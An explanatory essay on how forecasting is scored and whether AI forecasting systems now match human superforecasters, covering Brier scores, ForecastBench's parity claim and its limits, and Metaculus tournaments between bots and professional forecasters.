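# Whether language models forecast well enough to guide long-term planning and risk decisions

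## How forecasts are scored and why they might guide decisions

A probability forecast states how likely a specified future event is, such as a 70% chance that a certain government falls by the end of the year. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and psychologists have spent much of the past fifteen years testing how well people can make them about politics, economics and war. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now compete with people in forecasting contests. They usually enter as part of an AI forecasting system, which consists of one or more models, a search tool, a set of instructions and a rule for combining the models' answers. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that such a system had won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting site, which no AI had done before. The article also cited a July analysis that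 put AI systems level with the best human forecasters on a different set of questions.

People who plan decades ahead or must decide how seriously to take a danger might reasonably want to use that forecasting skill. Whether it would help them depends on what the contests measure.

### Questions and their resolution

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. A typical question in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy, by resignation, a lost vote or any other route, before 1 January 2012. The question resolves when the event occurs or the deadline passes, and the organisers can then compare each forecast with the outcome.

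Writing the rule is harder than it looks. In September 2011 the same tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The question resolved yes, but someone worried about a naval war would have learned very little from that answer.

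The forecasters' starting figure of 20% was a base rate, or how often similar events had happened in past four-month periods. Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust for the particulars of the case. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that when trained forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy.

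### Scoring three forecasters

A forecaster can be good in two quite different ways. She is calibrated if the events to which she gives 20% happen about one time in five, those to which she gives 70% about seven times in ten, and so on along the scale. She discriminates if she gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to the events that do not. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in her town and she forecasts 30% every morning. Her calibration is perfect, and her forecast is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. (Much of the technical literature uses "resolution" for discrimination, which is unfortunate, since the same word means the settling of a question.)

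The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, rewards both skills at once:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of questions, f is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, note in introducing their running test of AI forecasters. The main alternative is the log score:

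log score = (1/N) × Σ ln(p)

In this formula, p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

Three invented forecasters answer the same five invented questions. Ruth knows that 40% of questions like these end in yes, so she forecasts 40% every time. Omar varies his forecasts moderately. Jan is nearly certain of every answer.

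| Event | Happened? | Ruth | Omar | Jan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts its rate | yes | 40% | 80% | 99% |
| Finance minister resigns | no | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| Airline goes bankrupt | no | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Port strike lasts past June | yes | 40% | 70% | 1% |
| Parliament ratifies the treaty | no | 40% | 30% | 1% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.240 | 0.054 | 0.196 |
| Log score (nearer zero is better) | | −0.673 | −0.253 | −0.929 |

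Omar's squared errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, which total 0.27 and average 0.054. Ruth's squared error is 0.36 on each of the two events that happened and 0.16 on each of the other three, for a total of 1.20. Jan's is close to zero on four questions and 0.9801 on the strike.

Omar scores best under both rules, but Ruth and Jan change places because of the strike. The Brier penalty for a single mistake is at most 1, so Jan's four near-perfect answers outweigh his one large error. His log score for the strike is ln(0.01), or −4.605, which his other answers don't offset, so he falls behind Ruth. Had he given the strike 0.1% instead of 1%, his Brier penalty on that question would have risen only from 0.980 to 0.998, while his log score for it would have dropped to −6.908. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity. Choosing a scoring rule therefore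 involves judging how bad confident errors are. Mellers and colleagues checked their tournament results under both rules and a third, more lenient one, and their main findings held under all three.

Why square the errors at all, when simply averaging them would be easier? Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports f. Her expected Brier score on that question is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

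The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is zero only when she reports exactly p, so she expects the best score when she reports what she believes. If the errors weren't squared, someone who believed in a 70% chance would do best by claiming 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only honest reporting gives the best expected score, and the log score is strictly proper too.

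The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus the variability of the events, b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. Two of the five events happened, so the variability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Ruth has no calibration error and no discrimination, so her score is also 0.24. Jan's score is 0.046 − 0.090 + 0.240, which is better than Ruth's because his discrimination outweighs his calibration error. Five questions are far too few to measure Omar's calibration, since he used each number only once.

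The variability term can mislead anyone comparing scores from different tests. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. If a set of events happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who answers 5% to every question scores about 0.048, slightly better than Omar, with no skill beyond looking up a base rate. Brier scores can be used to compare two forecasters only when both have answered the same questions or someone has corrected for the difference in difficulty.

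### Where the human standard comes from

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the American intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin each year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

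Within the contest, the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. Both teamwork and training improved accuracy. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of volunteers in five teams of twelve. These first superforecasters easily beat every other group in the second year.

The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so its scores must be halved to compare them with those above. After halving, superforecasters averaged 0.125 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.035 in its last. Untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.23 and 0.13, so superforecasters did about as well at the start as these volunteers did at the end. The comparison is rough because people chose which questions to answer, but the gap is large.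 Part of it came from effort, as superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

Luck alone doesn't seem to explain the superforecasters' results. With enough volunteers, somebody will come out on top by chance, but lucky people should fall back towards the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that for two years running, the superforecasters as a group did not fall back. Some individuals slipped, but according to Kokotajlo, roughly 70% of those in the top 2% one year stayed there the next, far more than chance would allow. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research in which forecasting skill looks like a stable trait.

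The best-known measure of the superforecasters' lead also dates from 2015. As the Hindustan Times summarises it, they could separate events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a claim about discrimination, and other versions compare different things. Tetlock's book on the tournaments, as quoted by Kokotajlo, reports that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters were at 100. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021), a white paper from the company that grew out of the project, reports that they did better at up to 300 days than the crowd on the company's public website did at 30. The company has an interest in the result, so the 60-day figure is the better one to remember.

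All of these figures describe performance on a particular kind of question. IARPA's questions mostly looked more than a month and less than a year ahead, and Kokotajlo adds that the organisers picked ones on which a sensible answer would lie between 10% and 90%. IARPA kept the range short because it wanted to check the answers. "As good as a superforecaster" therefore means as good on questions like those.

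### The argument from forecasting skill to decisions

Forecasting is an attractive test of whether a model has an accurate picture of the world, because no one can memorise an answer that does not exist yet. In a backtest, where a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened, the outcome may be in its training data or search results, a fault known as leakage. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only about events that are still unresolved when the forecasts are submitted. One set of questions may also cover inflation, elections and the number of protests in Niger, so a system cannot do well across the set with a narrow trick. Metaculus (2026) makes much the same case for its own ongoing comparison of machines and people. Tetlock (2014) had already argued in *Forecasting Tournaments* that well-designed contests could answer questions about good judgement that were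 otherwise impossible to answer.

The test rules out memorised answers, but a model can still rely on memorised base rates or copy its forecasts from a betting market. A forecaster can therefore give an accurate probability without knowing why the event will happen.

Every decision already depends on forecasts, whether or not anyone states them. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff judged that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report later said that they had meant "not too good". Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean that success was more likely than that, and the invasion went ahead and failed. Mellers and colleagues, who retell the episode in their 2019 chapter, think that a number might have prevented the blunder.

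People have proposed three uses for AI forecasts in decisions of this sort. A planner could ask for the chance of success under each of several plans and choose between them. She could ask in what ways a plan might fail, and how likely each of them is. Or she could have in front of her an AI's verdict that some disaster is improbable, and want to know whether its forecasting record is a reason to believe it. The argument for each of these uses goes through the same steps:

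1. Accuracy: the system gives good probabilities on short-range questions with clear rules for resolution.
2. Transfer: it does about as well on the questions the decision depends on, which may look decades ahead, concern rare events, or be conditional (the probability of one thing given that another occurs).
3. Use: people who have these probabilities make better decisions than they would have made without them.

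Forecasting contests measure accuracy directly, but whether that skill transfers to other kinds of judgment has to be inferred. The inference has some support, at least for people. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tasks unrelated to predicting the news, such as working out the chance of an illness from a test result. The superforecasters tied with or beat both regular forecasters and undergraduates on tests of consistency, discrimination and logical coherence. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills, though he grants that the tournaments provide no direct evidence about events much further off. However, skills that go together in people may not go together in a language model.

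Using a forecast to make a decision takes a further calculation. For example, a company that depends on one supplier would lose £10 million if that supplier failed next year. It can line up a second supplier for £400,000, which we assume for simplicity would prevent the whole loss. If the chance of failure is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × £10 million. This exceeds £400,000 when p is above 4%, so the company should pay for the second supplier if the forecast is 6% (an expected loss of £600,000) but not if it is 2% (£200,000).

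Suppose the true chance is 6% and the system gives 2%. The company does nothing and is £200,000 worse off in expectation. The mistake adds (0.02 − 0.06)², or 0.0016, to the expected Brier score, which would hardly affect any ranking. Suppose instead that the true chance is 60% and the system gives 30%. That mistake adds 0.09, more than fifty times as much, but costs the company nothing, because paying is the better choice at either probability. Forecasting scores treat every question alike, while a decision depends mostly on which side of a threshold the probability falls. A more accurate system can therefore be less useful for a particular choice.

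The general objection to the argument is that each step can fail while the others hold. A system might forecast next quarter's elections very well but do no better than guessing about the state of the world in 2060. Even a correct forecast about 2060 might change nothing, because it arrives too late, addresses a slightly different question from the one the planner faces, or reaches someone who has already decided. Doubts about the steps also compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the three steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

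The objection is stronger for some of the three uses than for others. A list of ways a plan might fail can be valuable even if its probabilities are poor, because the planner can check each item. But someone who accepts an AI's judgment that a disaster is unlikely has only the probability to rely on.

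## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

Much of the evidence that AI systems forecast accurately comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run since 2024. Philip Tetlock is among its authors. In July 2026, FRI announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the test. This comparison is limited because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, nearly two years apart, and both could see a market's forecast for half of the score.

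### Where the questions come from

Half of each score comes from dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures from public databases. The databases are Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance, two collections of economic statistics, and ACLED, which counts protests, riots and battles around the world. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 FRI report by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from the previous month. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the past year. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later.

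The other half comes from market questions, which FRI takes from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People on these sites bet on events or forecast them, and in both cases ForecastBench treats the crowd's current probability as a market price. One question in the same round asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by 30 September. Another asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

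A new round of 500 questions comes out every two weeks. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. FRI scores the two halves separately and averages the scores.

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. On the baseline board, models answer from a fixed prompt without tools or market prices. On the tournament board, developers may add search, train models further or combine several models, and the prompt includes the market price. The parity claim is about the tournament board.

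### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters took part only once, on 21 July 2024, when 39 of them forecast on 200 questions. The AI systems of 2026 have answered none of those questions, so FRI has to correct for differences in question difficulty before ranking forecasters.

For market questions, the market itself serves as the yardstick. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of FRI's public code and data, sets out the calculation:

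1. Take the forecaster's squared error on each resolved question.
2. Subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.
3. Average the differences. A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market.
4. Add the market's average squared error over all the questions in the pool, which puts the result back on the scale of a Brier score.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their average squared error on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding that difference to the market's average over the whole pool, 0.0769, gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596.

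Since March 2026 FRI has converted its scores into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and a constant answer of 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 becomes 75.6. The paper first described the index as strictly proper, but an addendum corrected this. On a single question the index depends on the unsquared error, so it is not strictly proper.

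Index scores also drift because the pool average in step 4 changes as more questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their margin over the market had hardly changed. Index scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the results of everyone who answered them. The estimate depends on forecasters who answered more than one set. In this invented example, a human panel and Model B have no questions in common, but Model A answered both sets:

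| | Brier score on 2024 questions | Brier score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.10 | – |
| Model A | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Model B | – | 0.15 |

Model A's score was 0.06 worse in 2026. If Model A was equally skilful in both years, the 2026 questions were harder by 0.06. Subtracting that from Model B's score gives 0.09, slightly better than the human panel's. FRI makes all such comparisons at once with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each squared error as the sum of a term for the forecaster, a term for the question, and noise.

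But suppose 0.02 of Model A's decline came from its knowledge going out of date. Then the questions were only 0.04 harder, Model B's adjusted score is 0.11, and the humans are ahead. FRI limits this error by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. A comparison across two years therefore has to run through a chain of models, each overlapping with the next. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in October 2025 that their comparison of superforecasters with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 relied entirely on this kind of extrapolation.

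In FRI's simulations, ranking forecasters by adjusted scores came much closer to their true order than ranking them by ordinary Brier scores (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.64). Dominus checked the market half for a further bias. Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions, but forecasters on average did better against the market when its price was near 50%. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' margin only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

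### From a clear human lead to "likely parity"

In the 2024 round, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). Karger and colleagues found that leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median of a group of ordinary people, even when given news articles and crowd forecasts.

By October 2025 that public median had dropped from second place to 22nd. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%.

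FRI then opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the start-up Cassi AI had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The gap was the same in March, with the superforecasters at 0.086 against 0.103. FRI's straight-line projection then put parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* still reported a wide human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index.

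The gap then closed within three months. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a new Cassi system passed them on market questions at the end of June. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In tests of whether each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

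FRI also noted that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and includes systems too new for the main ranking. FRI considers these early results fairly stable, but three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters there in March had fallen below them by mid-April.

### What a p-value of 0.41 can show

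The p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about four times in ten. The data therefore give little reason to think that the two differ in accuracy. But a test with too little data can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Suppose that the humans are better by 0.010, and that the comparison has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.012. The observed gap must exceed about 0.020 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which will happen only one time in five. The rest of the time, the test will fail to detect a real difference. With a standard error of 0.003, it would detect the difference about 95% of the time.

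Showing that two forecasters are equally good requires choosing in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 0.005, and then collecting enough data to show that the gap is smaller. FRI's announcement contains no such test, and its human data could hardly support one. Based on only 57 resolved market questions, Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. That is an uncertainty of about 0.017 in either direction, as large as the overall lead that FRI equated in January with a year of AI progress. New AI entries cannot narrow the interval, because it comes from the human data.

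The Forecasting Research Institute described its results more carefully than some of the people who reacted to them. It used the word "likely" in its headline, warned that the results could change as more questions resolve, and added that many confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

### A human score from 2024

The most detailed criticisms come from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its main complaint, published later in July in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score that has not changed since 2024. FRI concedes part of this when it warns in its caveats that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

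The superforecasters might do better today, if only because they too can now use language models. The AI teams have also had two years to study the question templates, which were new to the superforecasters. Luck may also play a part. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster from FRI's survey about the benchmark, who pointed out that with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by chance. Systems from three companies reached the mark at about the same time, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all three are compared with the same human score, so if the 2024 group had an unlucky round, every system looks better than it should.

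A new round of human forecasts would resolve most of these questions. FRI promised one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. The case for parity also draws on Metaculus contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup for its claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its professional forecasters' latest lead over AI systems was not statistically significant.

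Good Judgment also objects that the 2024 group worked under conditions that don't suit superforecasters. The 2024 forecasters had many questions and little time, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company puts at least 16 on even a basic assignment and has them discuss and revise their answers. Since teamwork improved accuracy in the original tournaments, the 2024 score probably understates what a well-run team can do. Good Judgment fears that the new round will repeat the same conditions.

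A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) posted the October 2025 report, thought the comparison was unfair to the models because FRI compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. That was a good point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the newer entries, because xAI averaged eight forecasts from its model and Cassi combines several models.

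The two complaints concern different uses of the result. The comparison is fairly relevant to whether an AI system can replace a handful of skilled people working quickly, but not to a decision about cancelling a contract with a full team.

### Judgement or looking things up

FRI gave more weight to the market questions in July because they often call for judgement about new, one-off events. Dataset questions depend more on collecting figures and working out base rates, and FRI expects language models to have an advantage there. Good Judgment thinks the two types are hard to tell apart. It pointed to two of FRI's own examples of market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can start on the first with a sports database and on the second with a temperature series. Good Judgment's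 clients tend to ask about situations with few precedents and little data.

The examples don't show how common such questions are, and other market questions are much less routine. But Dominus reports that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considered them nearly settled. To score well on those questions, a forecaster mostly has to stick with the obvious answer.

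Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, used to think that systems that succeed by looking things up lacked the judgement to compete. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he suggests that people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it has less need for judgement. This argument is persuasive where records exist, but less reassuring for a planner whose question has no useful records, and ForecastBench contains few questions of that kind.

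### The price in the prompt

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions, although several newer models had entered. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median departure from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that staying close to the market price worked because markets are accurate, but that it showed little about the model's own ability.

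Other systems use the market price more openly. When a forecast from Cassi's January entry differed greatly from the market price, a language model reviewed the forecast and could adjust it. According to Bastani and colleagues, this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap that then separated it from the superforecasters. Good Judgment complains that FRI did not raise the problem again in its July announcement, and cites a Financial Times test on American interest rates in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it.

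Weaker models score much better when they are given the market price. FRI runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus calculates that they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

The superforecasters also had the market price on all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison is fair in that respect, but it measures what each side adds to a market forecast.

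Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, beat the market. For each entry, Dominus calculated the average margin over the market, then redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to estimate how much that average might vary by luck. Only two entries beat the market by a significant margin: Cassi's system of May 2026 (−0.0220, p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (−0.0173, p = 0.017). With 527 tests, a few entries will appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

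No one seems to have reviewed this analysis formally, but its figures are consistent with FRI's published scores. Dominus's headline claim, that no entry beat the price it was shown, misdescribes the test, which uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767. Against that older price, a typical entry's margin would improve by about 0.008, and a quarter of the leaderboard is ahead in a plain comparison of published scores. Dominus doesn't report whether any of those leads would survive the correction. The test does support the claim that no entry has demonstrably beaten an up-to-date market price, which a system with a search tool could often look up for itself.

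The correction also makes it very hard for a single good forecaster to pass. To pass on its own, the best of 527 entries needs a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, but 2,000 random draws cannot produce one below 0.0005. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is right for the superforecasters, who have been the reference group since 2024. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because FRI singled out Cassi's system for its high score on many of the same questions.

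Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found much the same on a smaller scale. He compared several systems, including his own, with the market price on questions from two rounds in late 2025. Grok 4.20, a system called Foresight and Murphy's system all failed to beat the price by a significant margin. Each had answered only 100 or 200 market questions, so a modest edge could have gone undetected. On dataset questions, Grok and Murphy's system clearly beat simple base rates, so at least some of their skill doesn't come from copying a market.

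Parity on market questions therefore means that AI systems do about as well as people when both are given the market price. Most planning questions have no market. The baseline models scored poorly without a price, which is a reason for caution, but they also had no search tools, so their scores don't show how Cassi's system would do without a price.

### Which horizons and question types the score covers

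ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the score can include only those that have come due. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts from July 2024 will come due in July 2027, their five-year forecasts in 2029 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034.

New AI systems are scored over a much shorter horizon. A system joins the tournament board 50 days after it first forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts can have resolved. Cassi's leading entry is dated to the 10 May round, 67 days before FRI announced parity. If that was its first round, its dataset score in the announcement was based entirely on forecasts of 30 days or less.

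Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so the score doesn't test whether a forecaster can estimate a range of possible sales, which a company needs when deciding how much inventory to hold. FRI planned to add questions of that kind in autumn 2026. In the original version, half of the questions for AI systems asked about pairs of events, such as whether the stock market would reach a record high and the American economy would enter a recession. Karger and colleagues left these out of the human set because superforecasters' time was expensive, so the comparison with superforecasters omits the questions that directly tested how well a forecaster understands connections between events.

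The entrants also receive their questions ready-made. A planner usually has to decide what to ask, and Good Judgment found AI systems much less reliable at this in its own trials. The systems wrote questions that depended on data nobody collects, left the resolution rules ambiguous, and missed the political context that would have made the answer useful.

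## Metaculus tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters

The ForecastBench parity claim compares people in 2024 with AI systems in 2026. Metaculus runs a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same new questions within days of each other. The professionals clearly won three of the first four seasons, but in spring and summer 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

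### Same questions, hidden forecasts

The spring 2026 tournament opened on 7 January, and Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. These included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. During each week's round, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. Builders could improve their bots during the season but could not intervene in a forecast.

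Metaculus selects professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, for their record and clear explanations. Ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' questions, which Metaculus picked at random from each week's list. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

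Metaculus has also stopped giving bots the combined forecast of its public users. This only partly solves the problem with ForecastBench, where entrants see a market price. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots (Wilson works for Metaculus). Several of the builders started from prices on betting sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket. One said this was hard to do well because the market's question rarely had quite the same wording or rules as the tournament's.

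The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of Pros. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot join the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. For a numeric question, such as the price of petrol in April, the forecast is the average of their probability distributions.

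Metaculus then calculates a head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

The score is the bot team's log score minus the Pro team's, multiplied by 100, where each log score uses the probability the team gave to what happened. Suppose the bot team gave the OpenAI filing 60% and the Pro team gave it 75%. If OpenAI filed in time, the bot team's score would be 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22.3. If it did not, the score would be 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47.0. The worse forecast can easily score higher on a single question. If 75% was the true probability, the bot team would lose 22.3 points three times in four and gain 47.0 the rest of the time, for an average of −5.0.

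### From −20 to almost zero

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

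The first four scores show no improvement, even though language models were improving quickly. In its analysis of the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus suggested that the Pros had got better at working together and that the new numeric and multiple-choice questions had hurt the bots. Metaculus also had a rough control, a simple bot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It came 4th of 55 in the first season and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. Its prompt and news source had changed slightly, but a fall that large suggests that the other bots had improved.

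In September, Wilson (2026) published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The Pros led by 1.25 points, which is well within the range of chance (one-sided p = 0.247). The estimate is also more precise than the earlier ones. Its interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, with almost the same number of questions, because scores varied much less between questions. The two teams' forecasts had probably moved closer together, though easier questions could have had the same effect.

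The spring interval extends to a Pro lead of nearly five points, which is below the leads of nine to twenty points in the first four seasons. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points and scores keep varying as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take until about 2031.

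For the summer, Wilson reported a Pro lead of 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The summer interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. The change since spring was not significant either. There is now evidence of near-equality from two seasons, but neither season shows whether the bots are still gaining.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This would happen if the Pros were usually a little more confident. For example, when the Pros give an event a 95% chance and the bots give it 90%, the bots lose 5 points if the event happens and gain 69 if it doesn't.

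Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots individually on the shared questions, where the Pros did much better. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and two bots finished ahead of the tenth. By summer, only four Pros beat every bot. The ranking somewhat overstates the Pros' individual skill, since each had read the others' forecasts before finalizing their own. Combining forecasts afterwards helps the bots more than the Pros. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots beyond that made the forecast worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

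The results also differed by type of question, though the samples are small. In spring the bot team trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on the numeric ones. Better forecasting may not fully explain that lead. On some questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, bot builders had raised their scores by assigning no probability to fractions, which people drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed. Its software also rejects the worst numeric forecasts, so bots avoid the penalty for them.

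### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup has attracted more attention than these tournaments. In the summer 2026 Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth places. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and the start-up Preseen's system came third.

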